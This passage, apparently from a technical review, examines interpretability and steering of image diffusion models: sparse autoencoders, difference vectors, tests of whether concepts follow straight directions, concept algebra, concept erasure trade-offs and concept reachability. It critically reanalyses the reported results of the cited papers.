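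Each stage has its own dictionary, so researchers can't follow a single feature through generation. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on whole sequences of activations from six timesteps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that each feature consists of six vectors, one for each timestep.

Joining the activations from all timesteps would waste most of the dictionary, since a linear formula can predict much of each activation from the previous one. They subtracted this prediction and trained the SAE on the activation at the first timestep and the remainder at each later one. If a beard appears at the third timestep and stays, it shows up in the remainder only at the third. The dictionary explained 31% of the variance in these remainders, compared with 18% for an SAE trained on the joined activations,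 but it explained less of the variance in the activations themselves (47% compared with 58%).

The features were also more specific in time. For 59% of them, at least three fifths of the change (measured by squared length) occurred between two consecutive timesteps, compared with 37% in the other SAE. When Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, they could tell when the switch had happened from the few features that changed most. This tests timing better than reconstruction does, because the researchers knew the actual time of the switch.

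### CASL and the return of supervision

The images that activate a feature most strongly may not show whether it represents an attribute such as smiling, because smiles also change the cheeks, the eyes and the shape of the face. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the concept first and then searches the dictionary for features that can produce it.

They train an SAE on the bottleneck of face, church and dog models. Its dictionary has 65,536 features for 512 channels, and it has no fixed $k$. The loss instead adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. With the SAE frozen, they fit a linear map for each concept from the coefficients $z$ to a change in the activation:

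$$\Delta h = W_\Delta\,z + b_\Delta$$

They train this map on 1,000 images with the same kind of CLIP loss as Asyrp, so the supervision comes from a pair of texts rather than labelled photos.

To edit an image, they usually keep only the feature $i$ with the largest weights in the map. The edit then simplifies to

$$\Delta h = \alpha\,z_i\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is that feature's column of $W_\Delta$. This formula shows how the work is divided. The SAE determines where to edit and how strongly, through $z_i$, but $w_i$ comes from the CLIP training and need not resemble the feature's own vector in the dictionary. CASL therefore adds the same direction to every face, in varying amounts, and its success doesn't show that the SAE's vectors themselves can produce smiles. Where $z_i$ is zero, nothing changes.

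He and colleagues measure precision by dividing the average change in a classifier's score for the intended attribute by the average change in its scores for all other labelled attributes. The table compares CASL with BoundaryDiffusion, Asyrp, and the best of three other editing methods. BoundaryDiffusion comes closest to using a CAV because it moves activations across a separating boundary. "No edit" means reconstructing the photo through the diffusion model.

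| Attribute | No edit | BoundaryDiffusion | Asyrp | Best other method | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 1.23 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.74 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

CASL has the highest ratio every time, but each figure comes from only 32 images. If the reported spreads are between images, the standard error of the difference between CASL and the runner-up is about 0.2 to 0.3 for the last four attributes, where CASL leads by at most 0.13. Only its lead on smiling is clear, and that depends on the classifier. With three other classifiers, the editing method SwiftEdit scored higher than CASL on smiling, and with two of them Asyrp did too. CASL scored higher than BoundaryDiffusion on smiling with all four classifiers.

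The settings also favoured CASL over Asyrp, since the researchers trained the Asyrp baseline on 100 images. The ratio uses absolute changes, so an edit that removed smiles would score as high as one that added them.

In a separate test that did use labels, a linear classifier given only the top smiling feature could tell smiling faces from others 67% of the time. With the top 16 features, it was right 99% of the time. Information about smiling is thus spread over many features, but using more than one for editing reduced precision because adding more of the corresponding vectors brings in other attributes.

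### Names, duplicates and different dictionaries

Some features in a dictionary are hard to name, even with careful labelling. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge of the picture, regardless of what the picture showed. They suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its error when an image contains fewer than $k$ meaningful concepts. They also found several features active on the same object, such as a bowl of food. These could be duplicates, or one could represent "food" and another "round".

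A feature with a clear name may not have the expected effect. Most of the up.0.0 features that Surkov and colleagues examined for one prompt had clear top images. Most did what those images suggested, but three, including one for pavilions, did not. An SAE detects a concept with its encoder, but an edit adds a separate vector from its decoder, so each feature's effect has to be tested separately.

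Training also affects which features an SAE learns. Surkov and colleagues cite early evidence from language models that separate runs find largely the same features, but they report no such comparison for images. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the training more widely, using different layers, sparsity rules and ways of preparing the activations to train 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers that generate images in one step.

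An SAE could reconstruct activations accurately while leaving most of its dictionary unused. One explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activation before training usually brought more features into use. It nearly doubled the number of features active in at least 64 images, the minimum for the search method, under one of the three sparsity rules, and more than quadrupled it under another. Failing to find a feature for a concept therefore doesn't show that the model has no direction for it.

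### Sparse features and difference vectors

Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with a simple difference of activations on 296 pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The two images in each pair started from the same noise. The SAE method found the features that differed most between the two images and moved them from one image's generation to the other's. The baseline used the object's whole activation, subtracting the bunny's and adding the pig's.

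For a given amount of change to the picture, moving SAE features brought it closer to the new prompt than the baseline did in eight of nine types of edit. The exception was deleting objects, which tended to reappear elsewhere in the picture. The researchers still call the baseline highly effective, and the SAE edit approached it as they moved more features. This is unavoidable because all the features together reconstruct the activation, apart from the SAE's error. The advantage of features is that one can move only some of them.

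Xu and colleagues tested single features on 1,000 edits, such as making a dress red or a table wooden. They used SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, matches images with text, and represented each feature by the average embedding of the image patches that activate it most. To make a dress red, they chose the feature closest to the text embedding of "red dress" minus that of "dress", and added its vector only within the dress's outline. Searching for "red dress" alone often found features for dresses, and gave smaller effects with every dictionary.

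The reference method adds the difference between the activations for the original prompt and for a prompt describing the desired image. In the table, gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the object and the requested description, and side effect is the LPIPS distance outside the object, both multiplied by 1,000. The SANA teacher is the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was derived.

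| Model | Gain, difference vector | Gain, best dictionary | Gain, average of 15 dictionaries | Side effect, difference vector | Side effect, best dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 30.6 | 147 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 60 | 54–55 |
| SANA teacher | 34.8 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 219 | 242 |

One feature achieved 78–86% of the difference vector's gain with the best dictionary, and 69–82% on average. In the two SANA models, it also changed more of the surroundings than the difference vector did. However, the difference vector requires generating the desired image first. Changing the prompt gave gains of 36 to 39 but altered the surroundings far more, with side effects of 290 to 421.

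These gains are probably too high in absolute terms. For each image, the researchers kept the strength with the highest SigLIP 2 score, so even a random vector would tend to show some gain. The main results include no random vectors for comparison. The researchers also used SigLIP 2 to choose the features, which may give the features an advantage over the difference vector.

Xu and colleagues computed a new difference vector for each edit from the image they wanted to produce, rather than using a difference of means. A vector averaged over 50 prompt pairs, as in CASteer, would lack that advantage and might do no better than a single SAE feature. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) compares SAE features with such averages for language models, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Surkov and colleagues made this comparison for images.

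## Whether visual concepts follow straight and separate directions

Adding multiples of a fixed vector moves an activation along a straight line, whether the vector comes from a difference of means or from a sparse autoencoder. But a concept's intermediate states may not lie on that line. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, with straight hair at $(0, 0)$, wavy hair at $(1, 1)$ and coily hair at $(2, 0)$. A linear classifier can tell each kind of hair from the other two, but the line from straight to coily hair passes through $(1, 0)$ and misses wavy hair. Linear classifiers can therefore detect each state of a concept even when no single line passes through all the states.

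### Five kinds of hair

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether visual concepts follow straight directions in FLUX.1, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. For each concept, they wrote five prompts that differed in one phrase, such as "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" and "coily" hair, and generated all five images from the same starting noise. They recorded what block 18 adds to the activation of each image patch, because removing this block's output made the images lose the attribute. They then drew a line from the average activation for the first prompt to the average for the last, and measured how far the activations for the three middle prompts were from that line.

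Their measure, the residual, is 0 if the displacement from the first state to an intermediate one lies along the line, and 1 if it is perpendicular to the line. Every intermediate state had a residual above 0.4, and most were above 0.7. Butt and colleagues conclude that at best 30% of the displacement lies along the line.

The 30% figure is probably wrong. In the two-number example, the displacement to wavy hair is $(1, 1)$, which has a length of 1.41. The parts along the line and perpendicular to it each have a length of 1, or 71% of the total, so the residual is 0.71. In general, a residual of $r$ leaves $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of the length along the line, which is 0.71 for $r = 0.7$. The 30% figure is right only if the residual is a ratio of squared lengths. The paper calls the residual a norm, which suggests ordinary lengths, but the formula that the appendix refers to is missing from the main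 text.

On either reading, the intermediate states are far from the line, and not much closer to it than unrelated states would be. The averages for five unrelated prompts would be about equally far apart, so any three would form a roughly equilateral triangle, giving residuals of 0.87 (or 0.75 with squared lengths). The residuals therefore rule out a straight path, but they don't show that the states follow a smooth curve.

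### Steering along a curve

To test for a curve, Butt and colleagues built KANSteer. An encoder $e$ converts a patch's activation $x$ into one number, its position along the concept, and a decoder $\gamma$ converts a position into a point on a curve. Steering by an amount $\alpha$ gives

$$x' = x + \gamma\big(e(x) + \alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(x)\big)$$

If $\gamma$ is a straight line, the added vector is the same for every activation, as in ordinary steering. KANSteer instead uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network to learn a smooth function of the position for each of the activation's 3,072 numbers. Training fits the displacements between all pairs of states and penalizes states that come out in the wrong order.

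The table compares the curve with a line fitted to the same examples. Unexplained variance is the share of the displacements between states that the fit does not reproduce in new images. FID compares the steered images with images made directly from the five prompts.

| Model | Unexplained variance, line | Unexplained variance, curve | FID, line | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.619 | 0.467 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
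| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.491 | 0.453 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.544 | 0.481 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted to the first three states only | 0.694 | 0.547 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

The last row is the best evidence for a curve because it tests predictions of states the curve was not fitted to. A smooth function can pass through any five points, but it predicts other states only if they continue the same path. The curve still leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained, and with four denoising steps it explains only about four percentage points more than the line.

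The FID values are harder to interpret. Along the line, hair tended to stay straight for a while and then suddenly turn curly. A set with too few images of wavy hair gets a worse FID even if every image looks realistic, so the difference doesn't prove Butt and colleagues' suggestion that the line produces unnatural images.

Results varied a good deal between concepts. The next table gives directional CLIP scores for one-step generation. These scores measure how well the change in the image matches the change in the text.

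| State | Hair, line | Hair, curve | Age, line | Age, curve | Expression, line | Expression, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.075 |
| Third | 0.124 | 0.209 | 0.056 | 0.084 | −0.010 | 0.093 |
| Fourth | 0.187 | 0.271 | 0.194 | 0.270 | 0.160 | 0.184 |
| Last | 0.139 | 0.283 | 0.256 | 0.314 | 0.177 | 0.195 |

Age lay close to a straight line, and hair curliness curved the most. For expression, a fixed vector, which moves along a straight line, did almost as well as the curve at turning a sobbing face into a laughing one, but it failed at the neutral face in the middle. The researchers chose the best strength for each state separately, so uneven spacing along the line does not fully explain this failure.

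The straight line used as the comparison for hair may not have been the best one available. The curve's predicted displacements had a cosine of 0.88 with the real ones, compared with 0.20 for the line. Yet only 25% of the fitted curve's variation was nonlinear, and only 14% for expression. If three quarters of the variation is linear, the curve's displacements are typically about 30 degrees from some straight line. A cosine of 0.88 puts them about 28 degrees from the real displacements, so that straight line should have a cosine of at least about 0.5 with the real displacements.

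KANSteer may also benefit from adapting its step to each patch, as CASteer does. The comparison included no straight-line method that adapts in this way.

### Who decides what lies in between

The prompts define the intermediate states, and some of the sequences could hardly form a straight line. The time-of-day sequence runs through blue hour, sunrise, midday, evening and night, so it begins and ends in near-darkness. The shadow of a tree goes from "faint" to "soft", "clear", "long" and "deep", which mixes sharpness, length and darkness. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly through a chrysalis that resembles neither. If activations record what the picture looks like, their path should bend in such cases, and the bend is weak evidence about whether a single property, such as brightness, has a direction.

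*Measured Sliders* (2026) avoids the problem for properties that software can measure, such as brightness, saturation and colour temperature, but not for properties without an agreed unit, such as hair curliness. It defines each level by a measurement of the finished image and trains small adapters to produce that level. In FLUX, a slider defined by text hardly changed the measured property, while the one trained on measurements followed the requested level.

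Alongside their work on prompt gradients, Skierś and colleagues tested linearity by moving Stable Diffusion XL's prompt embedding in equal steps from one concept to another, such as from "Person" to "Old person", and tracking the resulting images in CLIP's embedding space. Over 700 such paths, the average cosine between successive steps was −0.47, and they describe the paths as highly nonlinear.

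But a smooth curve would give a cosine near 1 between one small step and the next. Random jitter around a fixed point gives −0.5, because each point's random error enters one step with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. The result mostly shows that CLIP's vectors fluctuate from image to image. It supports the researchers' point that CLIP is a poor guide to a generator's own geometry, but it doesn't measure whether the generator's activations follow a curve.

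### Where a straight line is enough

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, the denoiser's prediction of the finished image also changes almost linearly with a small change to the noisy image. Butt and colleagues likewise call linearity a local approximation.

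Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, edit images with a single difference-of-means vector. They compute it from the text encoder's outputs for pairs of prompts and add it only to the relevant words, such as "man" when adding a smile. To find a usable range, they generate images at several strengths, try more strengths where neighbouring images differ most, and adjust the others until the differences are about equal. They then discard images that are too similar to the original or too different from it. Within the remaining range, the edits were smooth and the results were comparable to those of methods that require training, but larger steps also changed other attributes.

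These edits follow a straight path in the text encoder's output. The later layers are nonlinear, so they can bend that path by block 18. A curved path at one layer therefore doesn't rule out a straight one at another.

An attribute with only two values has no intermediate states for a straight direction to miss. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, derive a matching result for the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, which is essentially what a denoiser estimates. Suppose one part of an image depends only on its style and another only on its content. Their probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the score is the sum of a style term and a content term. If the style has $L$ possible values, the style term is always a weighted average of $L$ vectors, so its changes span at most $L - 1$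 dimensions.

With two values, that is a single line. With five, it can be up to four dimensions, so the bent path for hair doesn't contradict the theorem. But the theorem doesn't provide one vector for all images either, because the line can be different for every noisy image. Concept algebra, the editing method based on this result, therefore recomputes the subspace at each denoising step. If $P$ is the projection onto it, the edited score is

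$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,s_{\text{original}} + P\,s_{\text{new}}$$

which keeps the original prompt's content and takes the style from a new prompt.

### Antlers and sushi

The derivation fails when the effect of one concept depends on another. Wang and colleagues give the example of sex and species, and concept algebra failed when they tried it on this pair. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of a picture shows sex independently of species.

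Even concepts that seem independent can be hard to separate. In *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) projected the outputs for many dishes onto a subspace for regional cuisine. They measured how well the outputs grouped by region using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for tight, distinct groups. If ingredients don't affect the cuisine subspace, removing each ingredient's average and spread should hardly change the score.

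Removing them raised the score from 0.33 to 0.61 for prompts of the form "ingredient in region cuisine", but only from 0.61 to 0.63 for "food in region cuisine made with ingredient". Both forms used the same concepts, so how separable the concepts were depended partly on the wording of the prompt. For foods with strong regional ties, the score was as low as −0.17 before the correction. Turning bread into Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like top.

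Some edits changed the wrong part of the picture. The "boiled" and "poached" edits often altered the surroundings instead of the food, and the "Asian cuisine" edit added chopsticks and side dishes. Adding chopsticks might well raise an image's CLIP score for "Asian cuisine" even if the food stayed the same.

### Three fingers and the digit 3

A concept's direction can also be consistent within one kind of picture but different in another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined this in 46 vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector), including CLIP models and ordinary classifiers. They paired images of, say, two fingers with similar images of three fingers and computed the displacement between the two vectors in each pair. They measured the cosine between each displacement and the average of the others, and compared it with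 the same measure for random pairs. This test is stricter than linear separability, because a linear classifier can separate two groups even if the displacements between them point in many directions.

The cosine was significantly above chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture, and in 52.2% of tests between kinds, such as from fingers to handwritten digits.

| Change | Significant between different kinds of picture |
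|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

A weak effect can pass the test. In one classifier, the cosines for "two to three" were 0.45 to 0.59 within a kind of picture, while the significant ones between kinds were only 0.03 to 0.05. In a SigLIP model, which learns from images and captions as CLIP does, the cosines between kinds were 0.17 to 0.54. Encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to have more consistent directions between kinds.

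Age, which lay close to a line in FLUX.1, also had a similar direction in pictures of faces and of hands, perhaps because wrinkles look similar in both. The success of age vectors may therefore be a poor guide to how well vectors work for concepts such as number or wetness. The encoders don't generate images, so the study can't show whether a vector from one kind of picture would fail when added to another. But its results are consistent with Asyrp's difficulties on ImageNet, where whole and cut oranges had different activations.

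### Horses without donkeys

A fixed vector also has to change its concept without changing neighbouring ones. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied this problem when removing a target concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They averaged a cross-attention layer's activation over the image to get one point for each of many prompts, and treated each concept's points as a region. The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. They estimated it as the share of the target's points that have a neighbouring concept's point within the median distance between the target's own points. The estimate was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

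They then prove a lower bound on the side effects. Suppose that, after the removal, no prompt produces a horse with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and that moving an activation by one unit changes this probability by at most $L$. A prompt that always produced a horse must then move by at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/L$. Other concepts that share the region move too, so their average displacement $\gamma$ satisfies

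$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{L}$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, complete removal without side effects is impossible.

The proof relies on a regularity assumption to get from a share of the horse region to an equal share of all other concepts' prompts. That assumption would be implausible if donkeys were the only one of 100 other concepts to overlap with horses.

Two concepts can also overlap in this sense and still be separable. Suppose two clouds of points in 1,000 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 units apart. A linear classifier can separate them with 99.9% accuracy. But two points from the same cloud are typically 44.7 units apart and two from different clouds 45.1, so with enough samples the estimated overlap would be close to 1. In FLUX, a similar estimate was near 1 even for unrelated concepts.

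The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. The researchers tested 13 removal methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table gives averages for five of the methods. "From context" means that the prompt implied the target without naming it, as "a jockey at the racetrack" implies a horse. The original model showed the target in 58.7% of the images it generated from such prompts. The last column gives the accuracy on neighbouring concepts relative to the original model.

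| Method | Target gone when named | Target appears from context | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (edits attention weights) | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT (edits the text embedding) | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SAeUron (removes sparse autoencoder features; castles not tested) | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| SLD (guides denoising away from the target) | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO (retrains against attacks) | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

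No method both removed the named target from more than 90% of images and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. TRUST, which retrains only selected neurons, came close, removing the target from 94.2% of images and preserving 76.4% of its neighbours. SAeUron did worse than UCE on all three measures, so editing individual features doesn't automatically protect neighbours.

Damage also rose with overlap. STEREO preserved 32% of the neighbours of castles but only 2% of those of dogs. However, four of the five targets were animals. For five further targets, from snakes to cars, average preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The overlap estimate for castles also varied with the timestep and the model. It was 0.77 at an earlier step and 0.72 in Stable Diffusion XL, so the coefficient is better for ranking concepts within one setting than for predicting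 the damage to any one of them.

### Concepts that the training data hides

Sometimes no vector reliably makes a model produce a concept. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small text-to-image models on pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". They then optimized a constant vector to produce a given combination of shapes and colours, and counted how often all four properties were correct. They added the vector either to the prompt's embedding or to the U-Net bottleneck, as Li and colleagues had done in Stable Diffusion.

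With balanced data, vectors in the prompt embedding succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as naming the combination in the prompt. Bottleneck vectors did worse the more properties they had to change. The researchers then introduced three defects into the training data.

The first was rarity. As a property became rarer in the training images, success declined slowly until the property's frequency reached about 1%, then dropped sharply. Even when no training image showed a square in front, a prompt-embedding vector produced a square in front more than half the time. The training images did include squares behind other shapes, but prompting alone could not make the models put a square in front.

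The second was a perfect association, in which the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts could not separate the two properties, but vectors did so fairly often. Example images cannot do this for a CAV when two concepts always occur together. However, the optimization used pictures of the target combination, such as a blue triangle at the back, which was absent from the models' training data.

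Incomplete captions were the hardest defect to overcome. For instance, when the captions omitted the colour of the shape at the back, the models still drew shapes in every colour, but a vector selected the right one only slightly more often than chance. Average success fell below 30% when the captions included fewer than two of the four properties. When an optimized vector fails, it is stronger evidence against a usable direction than when a difference of means fails.

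Tests with celebrity photos, using hats and gender as the concepts, also showed a sharp threshold for rare concepts and poor control over uncaptioned ones. For Stable Diffusion itself, the researchers show only selected examples, including one in which a vector made a person walk to the left when the prompt had failed to.
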